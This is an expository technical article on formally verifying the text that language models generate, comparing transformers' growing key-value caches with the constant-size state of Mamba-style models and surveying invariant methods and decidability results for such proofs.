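# Fixed-state sequence models and the verification of text generation by invariants

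## Text generation as a loop and what an invariant proves about it

Formal verification proves by mathematical argument, instead of by trial runs, that a program does what its specification requires. One of its oldest tools is the invariant, a fact that holds when a program starts and that every step preserves, so it holds however long the program runs. Large language models are programs that generate text by repeating one operation until a stop signal comes. Most of the well-known ones are transformers, which keep a record of every earlier piece of the text, so the stored record grows with the text. A smaller family, the fixed-state models, compresses the past into a constant number of values. Mamba is the best-known example. Researchers developed invariant methods largely for programs with a fixed set of variables, which fixed-state models resemble much more than transformers do. Invariants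 might therefore make it possible to prove things about the text a fixed-state model generates at every length, which no amount of testing can do.

### The loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it returns the next-token distribution, which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function M: V^C → Δ(V), where V is the vocabulary, C is the number of tokens the model takes in at once, and Δ(V) is the set of probability distributions over V. Each round of generation goes as follows.

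1. Compute the next-token distribution for the current context.
2. Pick one token from it.
3. Append that token to the context and drop the oldest one, so that the length stays at C.
4. Stop if the token is the end-of-text marker; otherwise go back to the first step.

In autoregressive generation, each chosen token becomes part of the next input. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed when the token was chosen.

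Step 2 can use different decoding rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt always produces the same text. Sampled decoding draws at random from the distribution and can produce many texts from one prompt. The two can differ widely even in a model that seems fully trained. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, studied a small GPT-2 network that plans the manufacturing steps for machine parts. A version trained on 15% of the data got every held-out test sequence right but placed over 9% of its probability on completions that greedy decoding never produces.

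Sampling also complicates proofs that something never happens. The softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Any string of tokens is therefore a possible output under unrestricted sampling, however unlikely, and the claim that a given token never appears is false. An absolute guarantee requires a decoding rule that excludes some tokens, either greedy decoding or a sampler that discards every token below a threshold.

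The number of rounds is also unknown in advance, since the end-of-text marker may come after five tokens or after fifty thousand. In recent work on verifying generation as a process, Nazeri and colleagues handle this by fixing an output length L, which gives a tree with |V|^L leaves, one for each possible output. They explore part of the tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful outputs they find. The sum is a rigorous lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can establish that harm is possible but not that it is absent. Plain sampling gives a statistical upper bound. By the classical formula they review, if a thousand samples from one prompt are all harmless, the probability of harm could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 99% confidence.

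Spieker and colleagues cut the tree at 20 steps. With their vocabulary of 53 tokens, a full tree of that depth would have about 3 × 10^34 leaves, so they follow only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5% and drop any path whose total probability falls too low. That leaves an average of 934 states per input for the version trained on 1% of the data, and 16 for the version trained on 10%. If a run is unfinished at the depth limit, its probability counts as undecided. The method gives certified lower and upper bounds on the true probability of a good outcome, but they warn that a computed probability of zero for a violation does not prove that there are no violations. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) had earlier treated text generation as a Markov chain (a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities), and its analysis was also bounded. Neither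 method covers text of arbitrary length.

### States, steps and bad states

Verification researchers describe a program as a transition system so that they can reason about every length at once. The University of Washington's distributed systems course notes, *Lecture 4 and 7*, give the standard definition: a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a relation that lists which state may follow which. A state is reachable if permitted steps lead to it from an initial state, and the reachable set is the set of all such states.

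Text generation fits this definition in more than one way, depending on what one takes as the state. Spieker and colleagues use the whole string of tokens so far. Each step lengthens the string, so no state recurs, and probabilities are easy to compute in a single backward pass. However, the states grow without limit, which makes this choice awkward for invariants. The alternative is to use exactly what the loop carries from one step to the next, which is the model's memory and the latest token. In a fixed-state model the memory is a list of numbers of constant length, so the dimension of the state space never changes. Each state has one successor under greedy decoding and, under a sampler with a cut-off, one for each token that survives the cut. The initial state is the one the model reaches after reading the prompt, so a proof that covers many prompts needs an initial state for each.

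A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the term in 1977, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. In *Safety and Liveness*, Tripakis (2019) defines it formally as a property for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Nazeri and colleagues impose the same condition on harmful output, so that once the text so far counts as harmful, every extension of it does too. Their simplest example is a blacklist of tokens, where one forbidden token makes the text harmful whatever follows. "The answer eventually ends", by contrast, is a liveness property. No finite run refutes it, since the end-of-text marker might still come in the next round.

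Proving a safety property means showing that no bad state is reachable. Computing the exact set of reachable states is usually infeasible, so verifiers use an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains every reachable state. If this set contains no bad states, the property holds. If it does contain some, the check is inconclusive, because those states may all be unreachable.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) gives a toy network for which the computed bounds quickly become too loose. The network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and adds a term to a running value at each step, but that value is always 0, whatever the inputs. Tracking only the lowest and highest value of each quantity loses the connections between quantities, so the computed range for the output is 0 to 1 after one step, 0 to 2 after two and 0 to 3 after three.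 The method can confirm that the output is at most 2 at the second step, but at the third it returns "unknown", although the claim is still true.

### Why an invariant covers every length

Suppose a program has one variable, x, which starts at 0 and increases by 2 each round. The claim is that x never equals 7.

Running the loop for ten rounds gives 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, with no 7 among them, but this checks only those ten rounds. A stronger check is unrolling, which means writing out k copies of the loop body in a row and giving the result to an automatic solver. For a neural network, the solver can cover a whole range of inputs at once. Unrolling still checks only the first k rounds, and the network to be checked grows with the number of steps. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) counts (t − 1) · n extra nodes for a network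 with n memory units over t steps. In the classification of Hosseini and colleagues, a search of bounded depth can refute a claim of the form "always" by finding a violation, but cannot prove such a claim.

The test was enough here because x only grows and has already passed 7, but that reasoning is itself an argument by invariant. Adding 2 preserves the fact that x is at least 8, and without that fact the test would not settle what happens in the eleventh round.

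An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step leaves. To prove a safety property, it must also contain no bad state. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) writes these three conditions as Init ⇒ I, I ∧ δ ⇒ I′ and I ⇒ ¬Bad, where δ is a single step and I′ is the same condition applied to the state after that step. For the little program, let I be "x is even". Zero is even, an even number plus 2 is even, and 7 is odd, so x never equals 7, however many rounds the program runs. Each check covers at most one round, but the result extends to every round by induction, because if the state after n rounds is in the set, so is the state after n + 1.

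The same reasoning works when each step offers a choice, as in sampled decoding. In the University of Washington notes, a robot starts at the point (0, 5) on a grid and at each step moves one square either north or southeast. A danger zone of radius 3 surrounds the origin. The invariant is x + y ≥ 5. A southeast move leaves x + y unchanged and a north move raises it by 1, so no sequence of choices takes the robot below the line x + y = 5. That line is about 3.5 from the origin at its closest point, so the robot never enters the danger zone. The invariant here is a geometric region, which is closer to what one would look for in a neural network's memory.

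The hard part is finding such a region. The claim itself often fails to qualify, even when it is true. For example, "x is not 7" holds at x = 5 but not one step later, so the pair (5, 7) is a counterexample to induction. *CIll* (2026), which uses language models to look for invariants, points out that when the claim is true, the first state of such a pair must be unreachable, so it is safe to exclude it. But excluding 5 creates the same problem at 3, which leads to 5, then at 1 and, if x may be any integer, at −1, −3 and so on forever. To exclude all of these states at once, someone has to think of the invariant "x is even".

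Finding an invariant can be hard even in very small systems. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) describes a token-passing game with four true-or-false variables, and so 16 states, in which a dealer and two players must never all hold a token at once. No invariant made only of "or"s or only of "and"s proves this. The paper gives one that uses both: either the game is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has no token.

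Every safe system has an inductive invariant that proves it safe, because the set of reachable states is one. Verification, however, requires an invariant simple enough to write down and check.

### From recurrent networks to Mamba, and the argument in five premises

Jacoby and colleagues published their invariant method in 2020 for recurrent networks, which update a memory of fixed size with each input. By then the leading language models were transformers, so a technique for recurrent networks was of little use for them. Mamba and its relatives later brought recurrence back into language modelling. Hosseini and colleagues remark that their framework, which verifies agents acting in an environment, could cover state-space models such as Mamba, although their experiments use only recurrent and feed-forward networks. Extending this idea to a guarantee about generated text requires five premises.

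1. **Fixed-state models carry a state of constant dimension, and transformers do not.** This needs some care. A transformer with a window of C tokens has, strictly speaking, a finite number of possible contexts, |V|^C, so the contrast is one of growth until the window fills and of sheer size afterwards.

2. **Constant dimension brings the problem within reach of invariant methods.** A constant number of variables is not a finite number of states. The program above has a single variable and never visits the same state twice.

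3. **Verifiers can find invariants tight enough to be useful.** The set of all states is always an inductive invariant, and it proves nothing. A useful one has to be small enough to miss the bad states and simple enough for a solver to handle, in a memory with far more than one variable.

4. **A bound on the state carries over to the text.** Invariants of a neural network's memory are statements about numbers, such as "this value stays between −3 and 3". The properties people care about concern words, and the decoding rule stands between the two.

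5. **The proof is affordable, and the models that permit it are worth using.** A guarantee for a network of a few hundred neurons may not extend to one with billions of parameters. Nor is it worth much if a constant-size memory costs the model the abilities that people wanted from it.

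## What transformers and fixed-state models carry from token to token

The equations of the two kinds of model bear out the first premise, although a few designs sit awkwardly in between.

### The transformer's cache

A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention combines the current token with the earlier ones. The layer takes a vector x_t for the token at position t and multiplies it by three weight matrices, which gives a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The value is content that later tokens can draw on, and the key is a label for that content. The layer compares the current query with all the keys so far and returns

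o_t = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_t v_t, where a_i = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d).

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over every position j up to t. The weights a_i are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. A value gets more weight when its key points in the same direction as the query.

An attention layer compares each new query with every earlier key, so it has to keep them all. At each step it adds one key and one value to its cache and leaves the older entries unchanged. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the cache size as 2 · L · n · d numbers per token, for L layers that each have n sets of keys and values of dimension d. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 sets of dimension 128, so it stores 163,840 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes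 up 42 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes for a million. Designers have reduced the memory needed per token by sharing keys and values within a layer or by compressing them. The size per token differs by a factor of up to 12 among the six models that Singh compares, but in all of them the cache grows linearly with the length of the text.

This cache is a state in the sense of a transition system. *Bottlenecked Transformers* writes one round of decoding as (h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), with the cache as h, and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) argues that the old cache and the new token fully determine the new cache. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers as recurrent networks whose state is a matrix with g(t) rows at step t, where g(t) = 1 for an ordinary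 recurrent network and g(t) = t for a transformer. On this description, a transformer is a transition system whose state gains dimensions at every step.

### Recurrences with a constant state

The list of keys is necessary because the exponential ties each key to a query that does not exist yet. Linear attention, an older alternative, replaces exp(q · k) with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a fixed function that turns one vector into another. As *DeltaLog* (2026) explains, the model can then add up the contributions of keys and values before the query arrives. Leaving out the normalising denominator, the output is

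Σ_i (φ(q_t) · φ(k_i)) v_i = (Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ) φ(q_t).

The sum in brackets on the right does not contain the query, so the model can store the sum as a single matrix, add v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ to it for each new token, and then discard the token. The shape of the matrix depends on the dimensions of the keys and values but not on the length of the text.

Linear attention is a special case of a more general recurrence. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, define a state-space layer by

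h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t),

followed by a function that computes the layer's output from h_t and x_t. A(x_t) is the transition factor, which determines how much of the old state survives, and b(x_t) is what the new token adds. In a time-invariant layer A is the same matrix at every step. In a diagonal layer A may depend on the input, but it only multiplies each entry of the state by a number of its own.

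The update is linear in the state only when the inputs are held fixed. During generation, the inputs depend on earlier states because the model uses those states to choose each token. The upper layers also take their inputs from the nonlinear outputs of the lower layers. One full step of the model is therefore a nonlinear map, as in other neural networks.

Mamba uses diagonal layers whose coefficients depend on the input, which Gu and Dao (2023) call selection. Each block spreads its input over multiple channels and then does the following at every token.

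1. It takes a weighted sum of the channel's current input and the three before it, and applies a smooth activation function. This is the short convolution, and u_t is its result.
2. From the values u_t of all the channels, it computes a positive timescale Δ_t for each channel and two vectors, B_t and C_t, that the channels share.
3. It updates each entry of the channel's state by h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t u_t, where A is a negative number fixed by training.
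4. It combines the state entries with C_t as weights, adds a multiple of u_t, scales the result by a gate and passes it on.

Since A is negative and Δ_t is positive, the transition factor exp(Δ_t A) lies between 0 and 1. With A = −1, the state keeps about 90% of its old value when Δ_t is 0.1 and about 5% when Δ_t is 3. The model can thus keep content through a run of filler words and clear it when the subject changes. In Gu and Dao's default set-up, a channel with 16 state entries starts training with A = −1, −2 and so on down to −16, so its entries fade at 16 different speeds.

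*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in step 3 for both Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2. Gu and Dao's paper uses a slightly different input term, which makes each new state an exact weighted average of the old state and a target computed from the input. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) uses Gu and Dao's version to bound the state at every length and treats the released code separately. A proof about a deployed model must use the version that the model runs.

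*Muir* (2026) compares recent models by splitting their updates into a decay that shrinks the whole state, an erase step that removes selected content, and a write step. The table below uses the same division and adds the classical recurrent network, with its standard equation as given in *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026). I is the identity matrix, and α_t and β_t are numbers that the model computes from the input, normally between 0 and 1.

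| Model | State update | Effect on the old state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ | none |
| Mamba | h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t u_t | a separate decay for each entry |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | one decay for the whole matrix |
| DeltaNet | S_t = S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | erases what it held under the key k_t |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | decay and erasure |
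| Classical network | h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + x_t) | a fixed matrix W, then a squashing function |

The erase step in the two DeltaNet models comes from the delta rule, which *OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as reading before writing. The memory currently returns S_{t−1} k_t for the key k_t, and the update corrects it by a fraction β_t of the difference between that value and the new value v_t. If the key has length 1, the memory afterwards returns (1 − β_t) S_{t−1} k_t + β_t v_t, a weighted average of the old value and the new one. Linear attention would have added the new value to the old one.

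The classical network is the only one in the table whose update is nonlinear in the old state. Its state is also much smaller, and Mishra and colleagues attribute the weak language modelling of such networks mainly to the small state and less to the nonlinearity. A matrix state with 128 rows and 128 columns has 16,384 entries. A classical network with a state that large would need 16,384 × 16,384 weights in W, or about 268 million.

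### How many numbers each model carries

The smallest Mamba in Gu and Dao's main comparison of language models has 130 million parameters. According to the configuration file of a copy hosted on Hugging Face, it has 24 blocks with 1,536 channels each and 16 state entries per channel, for a total of 24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 state entries.

A comparable transformer has 12 layers of the same width, 768, since Gu and Dao use two Mamba blocks to match the parameters of one transformer layer. If it doesn't share keys and values, it caches 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 values per token, so its cache reaches the size of Mamba's state after 32 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the text length Gu and Dao used in training, the cache is 64 times as large as Mamba's state.

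A proof must cover everything the loop carries forward, including values outside the recurrence, because an invariant that ignored any of them would describe a different system from the one that generates the text. The short convolution needs the last three inputs of each channel, which adds 24 × 1,536 × 3 = 110,592 values and brings the total to 700,416, the equivalent of 38 cached tokens. Lahoti and colleagues showed that Mamba-3 can do without this convolution, but its recurrence also uses the previous token's input term, which the model then has to carry. These additions are constant in size and do not affect the premise.

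### Cases at the edge of the definition

Some transformers also meet the definition of a fixed-state model. With sliding-window attention, each layer attends only to the last n tokens and drops older entries, so Oren and colleagues write g(t) = min(t, n). The cache grows until the window is full and then stops growing. If the unused places are treated as empty slots, the state has the same dimension from the start.

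*Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) describes a less clear-cut variant, used in a system that transcribes documents. The system caches the whole prompt but only the last n generated tokens, so after T tokens of output the cache has L_m + min(n, T) entries, where L_m is the length of the prompt. The dimension of the state is constant for any one prompt but changes with prompt length. A single invariant in a single space could therefore cover outputs of every length from a given prompt, but not prompts of every length.

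Window models also differ from Mamba in how they lose earlier text. If each of L layers looks back n tokens and the model keeps nothing else, the output depends on roughly the last L × n tokens, and earlier text has no influence. Questions about texts of every length then reduce to questions about every stretch of roughly L × n tokens, which is still an enormous number of cases. A Mamba state has no such cut-off, since a transition factor close to 1 can preserve a trace of an early token for as long as the run lasts.

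Oren and colleagues also limited the cache of existing transformers without retraining them. Once the cache is full, their method drops the entry with the lowest attention weight at each step. On full-length books, with a cache of 512 tokens instead of the normal 4,096, the models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.4 points of the original. Answering questions about scientific papers needed half the normal cache for comparable results. A transformer can therefore be given a constant-size state, like those of the Mamba family, with some loss of quality. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the 512-token cache still occupies 0.28 gigabytes.

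Classifying a transformer with a hard context limit is more contentious. Developers train these models on texts of limited length, and the models often do badly on longer ones, which is a reason to count them as bounded. Oren and colleagues reject this, pointing out that a transformer can process any number of tokens while memory lasts and discards nothing along the way. For verification, the classification depends on what the software does at the limit. If it stops, every text has a bounded length, so the question of arbitrary length does not arise. If it drops the oldest token and continues, the state has a constant dimension and the definition applies. That dimension can be very large. For Llama-3-70B with a window of 128,000 tokens, it is about 21 billion values.

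A model with even one layer of full attention is not a fixed-state model, because that layer's cache grows with every token. If a single attention layer of width 768 is added to the small Mamba model, it caches 1,536 values per token. After 384 tokens, its cache is as large as the state entries of all 24 Mamba blocks combined. Hybrid models, which many developers prefer for their better recall of earlier text, are therefore not fixed-state models unless their attention layers have a window.

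### An invariant for a growing cache

A growing state does not necessarily prevent a proof by invariant, and Premise 1 matters only if it does. An invariant can be a statement about every entry of a list, however long the list is. In ordinary program verification, for example, a fact about an array of unknown length typically begins "for every index i". The corresponding statement for a transformer is that every cached key and value lies in some fixed set K.

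Such a set exists for any transformer that normalises the vector x_t before each attention layer, as most now do. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's D entries and divides by their standard deviation. The squares of the results sum to at most D, so the vector lies in a ball of radius √D for any text. At a width of 768, no entry can exceed about 27.7. Layer normalisation then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid E that depends only on the weights. Humphries and Midgley use a closely related bound on normalised vectors for Mamba blocks, and checked their lemma in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

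The argument for one attention layer, with key matrix W_k and value matrix W_v, runs as follows.

1. Let K be the set of all pairs (W_k n, W_v n) with n in E. It is bounded, and it is convex, because a linear map sends a convex set to a convex set.
2. An empty cache contains no entry outside K.
3. A step leaves the old entries alone and adds one pair computed from a normalised vector, and this pair lies in K. If all entries were in K before the step, they are all in K after it.
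4. The attention output is a weighted average of cached values, so it stays in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The values of K already form a convex set, so the output lies in that set for every query and every length.

Each layer has its own normalisation and K, so the same argument works for the whole stack. Many transformers also rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so enlarging the set of keys to a ball is enough. The proof holds for any number of tokens and meets all the conditions for an inductive invariant.

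This K is too large to be of much use. A transformer normalises its vector again before scoring the vocabulary, and this alone bounds the scores, without any reasoning about the cache. The objection requires a smaller K to prove something about the text. A smaller K is often available in the first layer, because the unrotated key and value there depend only on the token, so there is one possible pair per vocabulary entry. Excluding the pairs of tokens that have not appeared so far shrinks the hull.

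A safety property of generated text can be proved even when the model's state grows with each token, as in a toy transformer with one layer and three tokens. The attention values are 0.2 for token a, 0.6 for b and 1 for c. The model emits c if the attention output is above 0.8, b if it is above 0.4 but no higher than 0.8, and a otherwise. If the prompt contains only a and b, every weighted average of their values lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the next token is also a or b. The same bounds then hold at every later step, so the model never emits c, at any length and for any attention weights.

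### What the cache invariant leaves out, and what a constant dimension adds

Now suppose the toy layer always gives at least 90% of its weight to the latest token, and the prompt is "b a". The attention output is then at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the model emits a. The same holds at every later step, so b never appears in the output. The invariant "every cached token is a or b" cannot prove this because it allows any attention output between 0.2 and 0.6, and part of that range leads to b. The proof depends on which token came last, and the invariant contains no information about order.

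The hull is also the same for ten cached tokens as for ten million, although the number of tokens affects what attention can do. If queries and keys are bounded and the model adds no preference for recent positions, the largest weight that a single token can receive shrinks towards zero as the cache fills. The hull also omits relations between tokens. K constrains each entry separately, but whether a name matches an earlier one, or a closing bracket has a matching opening bracket, depends on several entries together. Any combination of permitted entries counts as a possible past, including many that the model could never produce. The problem compounds in a deep transformer because the loose output range of one layer determines the possible keys and values of the next.

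A fixed-state version of the toy replaces attention with h_t = 0.1 h_{t−1} + 0.9 v_t and keeps the same thresholds for emitting a token. Starting from zero, the prompt "b a" gives h = 0.234. Whenever h is between 0 and 0.25, the model emits a and the next state is 0.1 h + 0.18, which lies between 0.18 and 0.205. The interval from 0 to 0.25 is therefore an inductive invariant, and because it contains 0.234, the model never emits b after this prompt. The recurrence encodes the order of the tokens in a single number, and a bound on that number is enough for the proof.

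Adding "and the latest token is a" to the invariant repairs the earlier proof for the transformer. The combined statement is inductive and rules out b. More elaborate statements about pairs of positions could express some of the other missing relations. So a growing state does not limit which facts can be true invariants, but finding them is difficult because someone has to decide in advance which features of the past matter and how to summarise an unbounded number of entries.

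One step of a fixed-state model is a single formula with a fixed number of variables, and the same formula covers every step of every run. A verifier can give this formula to a solver without first summarising the past. It can also search for an invariant mechanically within a chosen template. A box template sets a lower and an upper bound on each value, so a box around 700,416 values has 1,400,832 numbers to determine. Richer templates can relate one value to another. In a transformer, the formula for a step gains variables as the run continues, so a check that covers all lengths has to replace the old entries with a summary such as K. In a hybrid, a verifier could use K for the attention layers and treat the remaining layers exactly.

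Premise 1 is therefore true of models that use fixed-state layers throughout, but it supports only the claim that a constant dimension makes invariants easier to state and to search for. Invariants can exist without a constant dimension, and a constant dimension does not keep the values bounded. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) points out that linear attention adds to its state but never removes old contents. If the same token keeps arriving with the same key and value, the entries of the matrix grow in proportion to the number of steps, and no bounded box can contain them. Ordinary attention has the advantage here, because its cache gets longer but each entry stays in K.

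## What a constant state size makes decidable

Premise 2 is that a state of constant dimension makes invariant methods applicable to text generation. One basic test of this premise is whether the verification problem is decidable, that is, whether some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. If the problem is undecidable, no such algorithm exists, however much computing power is available.

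Alsmann and Lange studied this for state-space models. In their setup, a model reads a sequence of tokens, outputs a number, and accepts the sequence if the number is exactly 1. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether the model accepts any sequence. Many safety questions reduce to this one. For example, to show that a filter rejects every text containing a suspicious word, one can check whether it accepts any such text. Because satisfiability is such a basic question, a proof that it is hard also applies to more elaborate safety questions.

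### Two counters in a recurrent state

If the model computes with unlimited precision, satisfiability is undecidable. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a finite number of states and two whole-number counters. At each step it picks a counter and adds 1, subtracts 1 or confirms that the counter is zero, then moves to its next state. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever reaches its final state.

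For any two-counter machine, Alsmann and Lange construct a three-layer model that accepts exactly the complete records of the machine's successful runs. Each token in a record specifies an action and the state that follows it.

1. The first layer has two state entries with a transition factor of 1. Each token adds 1, −1 or 0 to them, so they always hold the current values of the counters.
2. The second layer recovers the machine state that the previous token named. A small feed-forward network then checks that the machine's rules allow the step and that the counters permit the action. It outputs 0 for a valid step and a positive number for an invalid one.
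3. The third layer adds up these outputs, again with a transition factor of 1. The model accepts if the total is 0 and the last token names the final state.

The model accepts some sequence if and only if the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that decides satisfiability would also solve Minsky's problem. Satisfiability remains undecidable even when precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, because a counter cannot exceed n after n tokens and so needs only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens.

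Because satisfiability is undecidable, no kind of inductive invariant that a computer can list and check, such as a polytope with rational corners, is enough to prove every safe model safe. If one kind were enough, a computer could search all token sequences for an accepted one while also searching all candidate invariants. One of the two searches would always succeed, so satisfiability would be decidable. Undecidability does not rule out a proof for any particular safe model, but it does rule out a method that works for all models.

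### Whether decay makes the problem easier

The counters work only if the transition factor is exactly 1. Mamba's factor, exp(Δ_t A), is always below 1 in exact arithmetic. A counter with a factor of 0.99 never gets past 100, however often the model adds 1 to it, and its successive values get closer and closer together. This proof therefore does not cover Mamba, and it leaves open whether decay makes satisfiability decidable.

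The second layer of the construction gives a reason for doubt. It has to remember the previous input, and for a stream of bits x_t it does so with

h_t = h_{t−1}/4 + x_t.

In binary, dividing by 4 moves every digit two places to the right. After the bits 1, 0, 1, the state is 1 + 0/4 + 1/16 = 1.0625, or 1.0001 in binary, where the bits appear in every second place, latest first. h_t determines the last two bits because the four possible pairs correspond to separate intervals.

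| Latest bit | Previous bit | Range of h_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 13/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 to 4/3 |

The gaps between the intervals matter because a feed-forward network computes a continuous function and cannot jump from one answer to another at a single point. If the recurrence divided by 2 instead of 4, the gaps would close. The second layer uses only the previous bit, but in exact arithmetic the state contains every earlier bit as well, because two different histories of the same length always give different values. The transition factor is 1/4 and the state stays in the interval from 0 to 4/3, so a single number can hold a history of any length even when it is bounded and its recurrence is contracting.

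Storing a history is not the same as computing with it, but a small change to the trick gives a second undecidability proof that needs no factor of 1. The proof starts from the correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. An instance of the problem is a list of dominoes, each with one string of letters on its upper half and another on its lower half. The task is to lay one or more of them in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the text along the upper halves matches the text along the lower halves.

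The model reads one token per domino and keeps two state entries, one for the upper text and one for the lower. The base-4 digits 1 and 3 stand for the letters a and b. When the model reads a domino whose upper string has m letters, it multiplies the upper entry by 4^(−m) and adds the string, read as a base-4 fraction. It updates the lower entry the same way, using the lower string and its length. Each entry then encodes its whole text, newest domino first, and the model accepts if the two entries are equal.

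For example, suppose the first domino has bb above b and the second has a above ab. After the first, the entries are 15/16 and 3/4. After the second, they are 15/64 + 1/4 and 3/64 + 7/16, which both equal 31/64, and both texts read abb.

Every transition factor here is 1/4 or less, and Mamba's formula permits such factors because Δ_t can be any positive number and may differ between tokens and channels. Decay therefore does not make satisfiability decidable in exact arithmetic when the factors depend on the input, though this argument does not apply to time-invariant layers. But the proof depends on testing whether two numbers agree in every digit, which no physical computer can do for texts of unlimited length.

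### Four numbers between 0 and 1

Restricting the dimension does not restore decidability either. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved that width-4 ReLU networks whose output is repeatedly fed back as input can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Each network maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones, and its ReLU activation replaces negative values with zero.

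The construction relies on the same kind of encoding. One number holds the part of the machine's tape to the left of the reading head, and a second holds the rest of the tape and the machine's current state. Both use only the base-4 digits 1 and 3. The third is working space. The fourth handles a problem specific to verification, where the starting region is usually a whole box of points, almost none of which encode a valid tape. When the simulation reads an invalid digit, the fourth number rises above zero and stays there, so the verifier can exclude those runs.

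Therefore, no algorithm can decide in general whether a run from one box ever enters another, even when the system has only four dimensions and every value is bounded. Bournez and colleagues point out that their system is a recurrent network without step-by-step input, so the result also applies to recurrent networks in general.

In 1994 Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed that piecewise-affine maps of the plane can simulate Turing machines. Such a map divides the plane into regions and applies a different linear map and shift in each. Greedy decoding from a one-layer state-space model has much the same form, because each token has its own linear update and the current state determines which token comes next.

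The problem can be hard even without regions. Suppose a state changes only by h_t = M h_{t−1}, where M is a fixed integer matrix, as in a time-invariant layer that receives no input. Deciding whether a chosen entry ever becomes exactly zero is then a form of the Skolem problem, and nobody has found a general algorithm for it or proved that none exists.

### Fixed-width arithmetic

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. With b bits per number, d numbers per layer and L layers, a model has at most 2^(Ldb) possible states. Alsmann and Lange use this limit to bound the length of the shortest accepted sequence.

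1. Suppose the model accepts a sequence of more than 2^(2Ldb) tokens.
2. There are then more positions than possible combinations of states and layer inputs, so two positions i and j have the same combination in every layer. This is the pigeonhole principle.
3. What happens after a position depends only on the state there and the tokens still to come. Deleting tokens i + 1 to j therefore leaves the final output unchanged.
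4. Repeating the deletion gives an accepted sequence of at most 2^(2Ldb) tokens.

The exponent has a factor of 2 because the argument matches the inputs to the layers as well as the states. If the last token always stays in place, matching the states is enough, and the bound drops to 2^(Ldb). For one layer with two 6-bit entries, the bound is then 4,096 tokens instead of about 17 million.

An algorithm can now decide satisfiability by trying every sequence up to the bound. It doesn't need to store the sequences, because it can guess one token at a time and keep only the current state and a count of the tokens so far. By a standard theorem, an ordinary search can replace the guessing with a moderate increase in memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though possibly in exponential time.

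The problem is also PSPACE-complete for diagonal models with input-dependent factors, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Alsmann and Lange prove this by translating formulas of temporal logic, which describe the order of events, as in "a holds until b", into models. Each part of a formula gets its own state entry, and 6 bits per value are enough for any formula. The entry for "a holds until b" needs a transition factor of 1 while a holds and 0 when it fails, so the factor must depend on the input. The exact difficulty for time-invariant models is unknown.

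In exact arithmetic, Mamba's formula never gives a factor of 0 or 1, but rounding can produce both. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, any factor within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to 1, and a large enough Δ_t gives a factor that rounds to 0. So the formula does not rule out the hard cases for Mamba, although a trained model may never use such extreme values. PSPACE-completeness describes the models in a class that are hardest to verify, and many others may be much easier.

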